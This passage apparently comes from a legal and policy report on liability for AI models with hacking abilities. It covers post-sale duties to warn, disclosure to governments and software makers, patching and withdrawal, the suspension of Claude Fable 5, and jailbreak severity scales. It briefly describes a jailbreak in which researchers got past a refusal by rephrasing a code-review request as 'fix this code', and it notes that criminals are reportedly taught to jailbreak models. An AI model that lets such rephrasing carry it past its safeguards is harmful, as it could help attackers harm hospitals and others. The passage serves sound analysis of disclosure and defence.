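A state's delay in passing the new law matters because a claimant generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. If Austria had no new law when someone was harmed, a court might have to apply the old one, under which only knowledge at release counts. The victim could then try to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

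Most countries that have settled their approach to the development risks defence have kept their existing positions. The details below come from Reed Smith.

| Country | Approach to the defence | Effect for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Continues to exclude it for all products | No defence |
| Germany | Keeps it, except for products of genetic engineering | Defence available |
| Hungary | Keeps it, but limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed | Defence available |

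Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) likewise lists Hungary among the countries that have adopted the defence. Reed Smith reports no exclusion aimed at AI and does not report whether Luxembourg will keep its general exclusion. In Finland, the family of the patient who died in October would not need to argue about the "or".

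## The duty to warn after release

In Germany and most American states, a seller that learns of a danger after the sale may have to warn people about it, even if the product was not defective when sold. Liability depends on what the seller did after learning of the danger. A developer that knows about its model's hacking ability in September may therefore be liable for failing to warn people, even if it proves that nobody could have discovered the ability at release in January.

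### From faulty brakes to a general rule

The leading American case is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959), which concerned the power brakes of 1953 Buicks. Within weeks of the car's launch, mechanics found that a seal could fail and let the brake fluid escape, so that the pedal went to the floor without slowing the car. General Motors sent its dealers a bulletin and offered them free replacement parts. Dealers were to repair any affected car that came into the workshop, but nobody told the owners, and a dealer's assistant service manager testified that it was "a hush thing".

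In January 1954 an owner whose brakes had failed took his car to that dealer. The same assistant manager forgot about the brakes, drove the car across the garage and hit a mechanic, Robert Comstock, whose leg was crushed and later lost.

The court held that General Motors had to take all reasonable steps to warn owners once it knew of the fault, even if it could not reasonably have foreseen it. The company argued that a warning would have made no difference because the owner already knew his brakes had failed. The court replied that he took good care of his car, so an earlier warning would probably have led him to repair it before the failure. The assistant manager's carelessness did not excuse the company. Comstock had never bought the car, so the case also shows that a company can be liable to a stranger for failing to warn its customers.

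A hospital suing over the January model would similarly have to show that it would have acted on a warning. Records showing that it usually installed security updates promptly would help. The hospital would also have to overcome the argument that the gang's crime was deliberate, unlike a moment of forgetfulness.

Other courts followed Michigan, and in 1997 the American Law Institute included the duty in section 10 of its *Restatement (Third)*. The Pennsylvania Superior Court's *DeSantis v. Frick Co* (1999) reprints the section and its official comments. A seller is liable if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning after the sale, which means that all four of these conditions must hold:

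1. The product creates a substantial risk of injury or property damage, and the seller knows this or ought to know it.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

According to the comments, the duty applies whether or not the product was defective when sold, and breaching it is a form of negligence. Under the comments, courts should be careful about imposing the duty because finding the users of an old product can be very expensive. A seller usually does not have to monitor its products constantly, but may have to investigate if it has good reason to suspect an unknown risk, especially a serious one. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices have a stricter duty to keep testing and monitoring.

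A warning also doesn't generally excuse a seller whose product was defective from the start. If a court found the January model defective at release, the developer could not escape liability just by publishing a notice in September.

### The conditions in practice

The Iowa Supreme Court's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999) shows why the conditions matter. In 1993, a folding wing of a borrowed cultivator fell on Leo Lovick, a farmer, as he was preparing to use it. Wil-Rich had sold the machine in 1981, and its current owner had bought it second-hand. The company first received a report of a similar accident in 1983, and eight more followed. It started putting a better warning label on new machines in 1988, but did not try to contact existing owners until 1994. By then it had made about 35,000 cultivators of this type.

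Wil-Rich said it had waited because the owners were hard to find. However, its competitor Deere had started tracing the owners of a similar machine in 1983, and Wil-Rich had known this since 1987. The jury awarded about $2 million.

The Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 10 but ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jury that Wil-Rich had to warn people once it knew of the defect, but had not told jurors to consider whether the company could find the owners, whether the owners already knew of the defect, or how much a warning would cost. The evidence about Deere remained admissible. A claimant suing an AI developer could likewise point to a rival that had found the same ability in its own model and promptly warned the companies whose software was at risk.

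Lovick's case also shows that a state-of-the-art rule can leave the duty to warn in place. Iowa's 1986 law protected manufacturers that had used the best technology available but preserved their duty to warn of dangers they learned about later. Similarly, the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 600.2948* judges a missing warning by the information available when the product left the manufacturer's control, but does not limit the duty of reasonable care after that. In January 2026 the state's appeals court let an e-bike rider's claim over buckled front forks continue because the importer had received earlier complaints about damaged forks, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Hoeker v. Arba Int'l, LLC* (2026).

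In *Warning*, Lens (2014) found that most states recognised the duty to warn but argued that the duty should not depend on cost, because courts would then mostly hold small manufacturers liable. A small manufacturer can always warn its few customers more cheaply than a large one can warn its many. This objection is weaker for closed models, because emailing a million account holders costs little more than emailing a thousand.

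Some states reject the duty. In *DeSantis*, ammonia from an industrial freezer killed a worker almost 30 years after the manufacturer installed it. Her mother argued that the manufacturer should have told customers about safety devices that other companies had since developed. The Pennsylvania Superior Court refused to adopt section 10 because the state's strict liability law required a defect at the time of sale and did not allow courts to consider what a reasonable seller would do. It added that the mother would not have met section 10's four conditions anyway, partly because the plant had changed hands and a fire had destroyed most of the manufacturer's customer records.

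In 2010 the same court accepted a post-sale duty to warn for medicines, as Montgomery McCracken's *Pennsylvania Appellate Court Adopts Negligent Design and Post Sale Duty to Warn* (2010) reports. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to adopt the duty in a 2011 case against Ford but left open whether it might do so later.

Pennsylvania objects mainly to a duty to tell customers about later safety improvements. It has recognised a narrow duty to warn when a seller learns that its product was defective from the start. A latent capability was in the weights at release, so a claimant who could prove that it made the model defective might try to use this duty. But Gibbons' *Despite Developments in Pa. Products Liability Law, Still No Duty to Recall* describes the duty as excluding products mass-marketed to consumers, which would rule out most chatbots.

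### Germany's duty to keep watching

German courts expect manufacturers to look for dangers as well as to report them. Schwenzer (1987), in *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, traces the rule to a 1940 case about an importer that assembled taxis from American parts. The importer could not at first have known that the brakes were badly designed, but once customers' complaints revealed the fault, it had to do everything that could reasonably be expected to prevent accidents.

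In a 1981 case about a fungicide, the Federal Court of Justice went further and held that manufacturers of mass-produced goods must watch for harmful properties that nobody yet knows about and keep up with science and technology in their field. Schwenzer says the duty to warn applies especially to development risks. A German court could therefore excuse a developer for releasing the January model but hold it liable for not warning people in the autumn.

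The court extended the duty in December 1986 in the Honda case, about a motorcycle handlebar fairing. A manufacturer must monitor how its product works with accessories it did not fit itself. These include accessories the product needs or is designed for, and others so widely used that customers can be expected to combine them with it.

For a language model, the accessories would include debuggers, coding tools and the scaffolding that connects them to the model. A developer would have to monitor how its model behaves with the popular ones. It probably would not have had to monitor the researcher's program while the program was private, but it would once many people used it. By contrast, the directive's concept of control excludes connections that the developer merely makes possible. In the Honda case, the court also applied the monitoring duty to a German sales company that was the foreign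 manufacturer's only representative in the country, so the German subsidiary of an American or Chinese AI company might have the same duty.

The monitoring duty comes from German negligence law, not the directive, so the directive's restriction to natural persons would not prevent the hospital from suing for damage to its property. The hospital would have to show that the developer was at fault.

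### Does the developer have to warn anyone?

If an American court accepts that a model is a product, the four conditions give different answers for closed and open-weight models.

The developer of a closed model will usually find it harder than the developer of an open-weight model to deny that it knew or should have known of the danger. The comments to section 10 excuse sellers from constant monitoring because it is usually too burdensome, but the developer of a closed model already has records of requests on its own servers. If those records show repeated attempts to break into hospital software, the developer has reason to investigate. A hacking score that was still rising when the tests stopped might also be reason enough. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, so it relies mainly on published research and reports from outsiders to learn of dangers.

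A private report from the researcher would give either developer actual knowledge, and leaving it unread would be risky. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, a man was badly hurt when he fell from the back of a golf car. Three years earlier, a lawyer had written to the manufacturer, Textron, about someone who had died in the same way. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently did not pass the information on within the company. The court let the claimants use this letter, among other evidence, to argue that Textron should have warned people after the sale.

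The developer must also be able to identify the people to warn. The developer of a closed model knows its account holders, but they are not the people in danger. The gang has an account, while the hospital has never used the model. Under the comments, recipients can be non-buyers who are able to reduce the risk, and the seller can identify them as a group rather than by name. The maker of the vulnerable software is often the easiest recipient to find. A single message to that company could protect thousands of organisations, and the developer can send it whether the model is open or closed.

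Warning users is much harder after an open-weight release. The developer may not know who downloaded the model, much as the freezer manufacturer did not know who still owned its machines. The developer can put a notice on the download page, but people who already have a copy may never return to it.

Potential victims must also be unaware of the danger. In *Jenks*, the court judged this by what a reasonable seller would assume, not by what the injured man actually knew. After the researcher publishes the method on 20 September, the developer might argue that everyone knows of the danger, but it could reasonably assume only that security specialists had read the research, not that every hospital administrator had.

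A warning is useful only if people can act on it. A hospital can do little with the news that a language model is good at hacking, but it can prevent an attack if it is told which update to install and by when. Warning the model's users does little about deliberate misuse. Honest businesses running an open-weight model could add a filter or install a corrected version, but a gang using it to hack hospitals would do neither. Warning users would help much more if the danger were fatal medical advice.

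The risk would probably justify the burden of warning for both kinds of model, because an attack can kill patients and sending a few messages to software companies takes very little effort. The developer of a closed model would have a strong argument that it did not need to warn anyone if it had added a filter that worked and nobody had used the method before. But if the gang had already used the model to write its attack, the filter would come too late to protect the hospital.

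With a closed model, it is also unclear when the sale happened, because the developer keeps supplying the same model to new subscribers. The Iowa court required the extra conditions partly because manufacturers usually lose control of a product when they sell it. The court noted that they can easily label products they still control. Someone who subscribed in October could argue that the developer owed them the ordinary duty to warn at the time of sale, which would not require them to prove that the developer could find and reach them.

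### What attackers learn from a warning

A public warning about car brakes helps drivers and does little harm to anyone else. But a public warning that the January model can write working attacks also helps criminals. Even if the warning leaves out technical details, they learn which model to try and that they are likely to succeed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), the AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks.

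Section 10 does not address this problem, and its comments discuss the burden of a warning mainly as the expense of finding and contacting people. But the test is what a reasonable person would do, so a court could accept the danger of helping attackers as a reason to leave out details, wait for a fix or tell fewer people, though it is a much weaker reason for telling nobody.

Telling only a few people is easiest to justify when they can protect everyone else. General Motors told its dealers, but they could repair only the cars that came in, and the other owners kept driving. A software company can send an update to all its customers, and the developer of a closed model can add a filter for all its users at once. A developer might worry that warning a small group would create a duty to warn everyone. In the Illinois case, Ford had told police forces, but not private owners, about equipment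 to reduce the risk of fuel-tank fires, and the state's Supreme Court held that this did not create a duty to private owners.

Secrecy is harder to justify if attackers already know the method. If the developer's records show that a gang is using it, staying silent mainly keeps potential victims ignorant. The developer should then warn more people sooner, even though some other criminals will learn the method from the warning.

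### Who should hear what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds and trains its models. Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. The government bodies receiving this information should be able to keep it secure, understand it and act on it impartially. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field.

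This policy proposal goes further than section 10. A seller's duty concerns the risk from its own product, so it probably does not have to help a competitor make a different model safer. Competitors still need the information, because a method that works on one model may work on others. Several leading developers have already agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Separate laws require some reports to governments.

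The table gives a reasonable order for warnings about the January model's hacking ability, assuming that the researcher reports it privately on 1 September.

| Recipient | What to tell them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government cybersecurity agencies | The full method and any signs that attackers are using it | As soon as the developer has confirmed the finding |
| Makers of the vulnerable software | The flaws that the model exploited, but not how to make it find them | At the same time |
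| Other developers | Enough of the method to test their own models | Once they have agreed to keep it secret |
| Businesses building on the model | What misuse to look for and which safeguards to install | When a safeguard is ready, or earlier if they can limit the misuse themselves |
| Hospitals and other likely victims | Which update to install and how urgent it is | When the update is ready, or earlier if they can protect themselves in another way |
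| The public | What the model could do and how the developer responded | After the fixes, or earlier if attackers already know |

The warning to the hospital does not have to mention the AI model, because an instruction to install an urgent update protects the hospital just as well and reveals less to criminals. Skilled attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, so hospitals that delay the update may be in more danger than before it was released.

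In the example, the researcher published the method on 20 September, and the developer finished its filter on 4 October. If the researcher had waited for the filter, the gang could not have used the published method on the unfiltered closed model, and the software makers would have had about a month to correct the flaws. Waiting would not have helped if the gang had found the method by itself, so the developer should warn the software makers immediately instead of relying on its filter.

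For an open-weight model, the filter would protect only people who chose to install it. The publication date should depend mainly on how quickly the hospitals can install their updates. Businesses that run their own copies would also need the warning earlier, because the developer cannot add a safeguard for them.

This order would not work as well for a biological danger. No update can make people immune to a new poison or virus, so publishing the details would do little to protect the public and might greatly help an attacker. The developer should still tell biosecurity agencies and other developers quickly, but it may never be safe to publish the method.

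### How outsiders report what they find

All this assumes that the researcher can reach someone at the company who will act. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers often could not as of August 2026. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had programmes for reporting security flaws, they excluded jailbreaks.

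Google instead relied on tools in its products, such as a thumbs-down button that does not confirm that a report was received. SpaceXAI gave an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. A court might treat Barton-Cooper's email much like the letter to Textron.

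OpenAI and Anthropic ran programmes that paid for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, which could prevent them from discussing what they found even after the company had fixed it. It was unclear whether they could tell another developer whose model had the same weakness. Each company decided for itself how serious a report was, using criteria it did not publish. Researchers outside these programmes had no safe way to report such a jailbreak, and their tests might have broken the company's terms of use.

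Anthropic was more open about hacking. After an alleged jailbreak led the American government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5, the company created a reporting channel that anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic does not pay for reports, but researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with the company, and may report them to other developers.

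Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two fields to outside pressure on Anthropic. They may be right, but there is also good reason to be more careful with biology, because people's bodies cannot be updated the way hospital software can. That does not justify stopping researchers from warning governments or other affected developers.

Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so he has an interest in better access. His experience is still informative because he has personal contacts at several companies. He says the companies listen to him but dispute how serious his findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from acknowledging reports.

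Most of these channels are for jailbreaks, so they may not suit someone who has found a latent capability. The researcher in the example did not get past any safeguard. A form for reporting which safeguard failed would have no obvious place to say that the model is much better at hacking than its developer believed.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements that protect the harmful details but let researchers alert governments and affected developers immediately, and describe their work in general terms after a fix. They also want developers to publish their criteria for judging reports and to accept reports all year. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would check each report against a common standard, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. After that period,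 it would release statistics on how quickly each company fixed its models and help researchers publish.

The proposal follows an arrangement that has existed for ordinary software since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, receives reports of security flaws, works with the affected companies on fixes, and publishes an advisory once the fixes are available. Under this practice, known as coordinated disclosure, researchers traditionally stayed silent for a few months while companies worked on a fix, so no company could keep a flaw secret indefinitely. During those months, researchers could still tell other affected parties in private.

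In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to respond to the reports.

Coordinated disclosure works best when someone can fix the problem before the period of secrecy ends. A developer can fix a closed model, and software makers can fix the flaws that a model exploits, but nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A clearing house would therefore need a different rule for open-weight models. It might keep the method secret until most potential victims had installed their updates. Potential victims of a biological capability have no update to install, so the clearing house might have to disclose that the danger exists but keep the method secret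 indefinitely.

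## Patching and withdrawing a model

A warning does not stop the gang from using the January model. The developer of a closed model can stop them by patching the model or ending access, but judges and legislators have been slower to require repairs and recalls than to require warnings. The most informative case so far began in June 2026, when an order from the American government led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 for everyone, three days after releasing it.

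### What each remedy costs

A new filter is usually the quickest patch, because the developer can add it without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes its filters as smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like harmful hacking. Defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same thing, so Anthropic sets the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. Widening this "safety margin" catches more attacks but also obstructs more honest programmers. The filters also block penetration testing, in which security experts attack a client's systems with permission, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably limit such work to people it trusts.

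The developer can also train the model to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the ability to produce them, so a jailbreak may still elicit them. Retraining takes longer than adding a filter, and the developer has to repeat its tests in case the training has changed something else.

The developer could also restrict who uses the model, or how. It could offer the coding tools only to vetted security firms, but would then have to check who its customers are. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest reducing the amount of text a model can take into account at once, or resetting each session after a set number of requests. These limits might work well against hacking, because AISI's tests showed that difficult attacks need long runs. But they would also hinder honest customers with long programming jobs, and a patient attacker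 might save its work and continue in a new session.

The most thorough patch is to remove the skill itself, by training the model further or trying to erase particular concepts from its weights. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert, argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that nobody can remove the ability at issue in the Fable case without making the model worse at fixing flaws and checking the fixes.

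Withdrawing a model stops all misuse of it at once, but customers also lose its legitimate uses. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break applications built on the model, send customers to less careful competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft ended its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta ended its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either. For models in wider use, O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging a fallback in advance and considering exemptions for vetted customers such as emergency services. In one of their scenarios, however, a company cuts off even its vetted customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

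### Updates and recalls in liability law

The 2024 directive creates liability for harm caused by a missing safety update but does not require anyone to supply one. The patient's family can therefore claim compensation after the attack, but nobody can use the directive to make the developer install a filter beforehand.

American law is more lenient. Under section 11 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts a recall voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. The drafters feared that a general duty would force manufacturers to recall old products whenever they designed safer ones.

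In *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995), a worker injured by a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, argued that the manufacturer should have recalled or repaired it after the sale. The Michigan Supreme Court had held in *Comstock* that General Motors had to warn owners about faulty car brakes, but it refused to add a duty to recall or repair. It thought a design case should focus on the time of manufacture, and that legislators and government agencies were better placed to decide when a recall was worth its cost.

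These reasons are less convincing for a closed model. A maker of press brakes would have to trace its machines and send engineers to factories, whereas an AI developer can change the model on its own servers. The developer also supplies the model again every time the model answers a request. A claimant could argue that the developer was continuing to supply a product it knew to be dangerous, rather than failing to recall an old one, and ordinary negligence law might cover that.

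A developer that withdraws its model voluntarily must do so carefully. If it announced a suspension but left the model running through a cloud company that resells it, and the gang gained access that way, the hospital could argue that the developer had carried out the recall carelessly.

In 2008, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered whether a manufacturer had to pay for repairs to its electrically adjustable care beds. A public care insurance fund had supplied the beds to patients at home. When the beds proved to be a fire and injury risk, the fund paid to have them refitted and sued the manufacturer for the money, but lost. The court held that a manufacturer must do what is necessary to protect people from injury, which does not generally include paying to make the product safe. A warning, or advice to stop using the product, may be enough.

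The court allowed for exceptions. A manufacturer may have to do more than warn if it has reason to think that users will not understand the warning, or will deliberately ignore it and endanger other people. A criminal gang is an extreme example of the second exception. The January developer would have difficulty arguing in Germany that a notice was enough, particularly since it could add a filter remotely.

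### How far the Cyber Resilience Act reaches

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a duty to patch. Makers of "products with digital elements", meaning software and connected devices, must correct vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. These rules take effect on 11 December 2027. They will apply to a product already on the market by then only if its maker later modifies it substantially, so they would not initially apply to the January 2027 model.

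The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, and they also cover older products. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

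It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI models. A chatbot app installed on a phone is a product with digital elements, and the hosted model behind it probably counts as part of the product if the app could not work without it. A model available only through a website or a programming interface is probably outside the Act, because a separate EU law deals with cloud services. Published weights are harder to classify. The Act defines software as computer code, and weights are not obviously code, although the program that runs them is. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

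Even if the Act covers the January model, the model's hacking ability is probably not a "vulnerability", because under the Act that means a weakness in the product itself. The maker of the hospital's software would have to send the reports instead.

A jailbreak fits the definition better, because it exploits a weakness in the model's safeguards. But the duty to report applies only if there is also reliable evidence that an attacker exploited the weakness in a system without the system owner's permission. A gang that jailbreaks a hosted model arguably does this, since the developer owns or rents the servers and its terms forbid such use. If the gang runs a downloaded model on its own computer, it owns the system and so doesn't lack the owner's permission.

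### The European power to withdraw a model

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission a more direct power. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The article calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

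The Commission may first discuss the problem with the developer and can make any promises the developer offers legally binding. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation of the model gives rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is the most severe remedy, but the article sets no test for it beyond the general requirement that the request be necessary and appropriate. A developer could challenge a withdrawal in the EU's courts as disproportionate, but it would have to argue about what this vague condition means.

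### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters meant to stop users from using the model's strongest hacking skills. The company, the American and British governments and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past these safeguards.

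Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. But AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days, according to Fable 5's documentation, as cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS.

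Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found another way past the safeguards that week and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did, adding that the hacking skills of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies contacted the government, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

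Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An official told Axios that the two sides had talked for hours that morning. A source at Anthropic instead described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down and no explanation of the threat.

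At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity and privacy, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the administration's real goal had been to block everyone, including Americans.

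The dispute concerned a jailbreak, not a latent capability. Anthropic had built Fable 5's safeguards because it knew that the underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking. It had also said at launch that people would probably find jailbreaks, which would have made the development risks defence very hard to use if a jailbreak had led to somebody being injured in Europe.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies the order's two legal grounds as a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither comes from product safety law. Because the letter required a licence instead of a recall, it probably would not have triggered section 11 of the *Restatement*.

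Lawyers disagreed about whether export law gave Lutnick this power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible but noted that the clearest thing to control was the model's weights, which users of a hosted model never receive. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful because regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. An Anthropic customer sued the government on 23 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a congressional letter asking what the factual basis for the order was and whether the department had followed the required procedure.

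### What each side claimed

In his letter, Lutnick described the danger as military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia using the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak could not be called minor because it gave access to a cyberweapon. A source told the news outlet Semafor that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. In July the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) also reports him saying that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to.

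Moussouris read Amazon's research paper at Anthropic's request. By her account, the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, so they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass of the safeguards.

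Anthropic first said that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, it found that its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. On this evidence, the technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic also objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases by the leading developers.

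These tests are useful, but the announcement reports only what the weaker models could do, not how reliably they did it or how much help they needed. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Officials may have feared that a similar trick would unlock the skills that made Mythos 5 unusual, and tests on weaker models cannot show whether it would.

Most of the security experts who spoke publicly opposed the order, and more than 80 signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. The signatories thought models of this class were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that a comparable OpenAI product remained unrestricted. Probably few of the signatories had seen the evidence, since Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who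 had read the paper.

Other commentators criticised the procedure without deciding who was right about the danger. The law professor Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, accepted that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern. An article in War on the Rocks argued that a structured process and proportionate remedies are needed even when the technical evidence is sound. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

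On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms and the list of users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during everyday programming, although users had complained about excessive blocking before the suspension, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that good, it is hard to see what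 justified almost three weeks without the model, and the new filter shows only that Anthropic could block one technique quickly.

Customers had no time to prepare. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to search for every internal tool that might call either model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest version. It also warned that moving to another model might require new checks on data handling and contracts. Older Anthropic models stayed available throughout, which must have reduced the disruption considerably.

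### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had no agreed way to say how serious the jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, for findings of no concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The company scores a jailbreak on four measures and adds the scores together:

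- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique

The total sets a minimum level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It can raise the level if, for instance, the model reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or nobody can fix the problem soon. Examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) include a public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack, which scores CJS-4, and a simple database attack found in common tutorials, which scores CJS-0.

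A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain receives CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. This rule determines how the scale treats a danger that every developer's model shares. Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks, but a developer could also use it to score the researcher's September method.

| Measure | No rival model can do the same | Every rival model can do the same |
|---|---|---|
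| Capability gain | High, because attackers gain a new ability | Zero |
| Breadth | High if it works on many kinds of software | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | High, because the program automates the retries | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Low while private, and the maximum once published | Not scored |
| Likely level | High or critical after publication | CJS-0 |

The model, the attack and the danger to the hospital are the same in both columns. If five companies released such models in the same week, each could truthfully say that its model added nothing to what the other four offered.

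Anthropic defends this shifting baseline with the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found the flaw before then would have scored highly, while one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. That is sensible, but the danger fell mainly because defenders learned of the flaw and could repair it. A baseline can also rise because attackers have more models to choose from, and the scale treats this the same way even though the danger may be as great as before or greater.

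A skill should count as "available" elsewhere only if attackers can get it from a rival model with similar effort. Suppose a rival model has the same hacking skill, but good safeguards block access to it. If Anthropic counted that skill as available, and the rival company did the same with Anthropic's model, each could dismiss jailbreaks of its own model by pointing to the other's. In the Fable case, Anthropic said that other models found the flaws without any bypass, which is the right comparison.

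Shortly before Anthropic's scale, CNAS proposed one in which the government does the scoring. The score depends on how broad the jailbreak is, whether it works in long automated tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can reproduce it. If the material is already available, the score for danger is lower, but the assessment continues. CNAS also links severity to responses ranging from patching the particular jailbreak, through wider changes to safeguards and identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. This scale seems better than Anthropic's for deciding on withdrawal, because a danger that also exists elsewhere still gets a score, and a low score can still lead to a patch.

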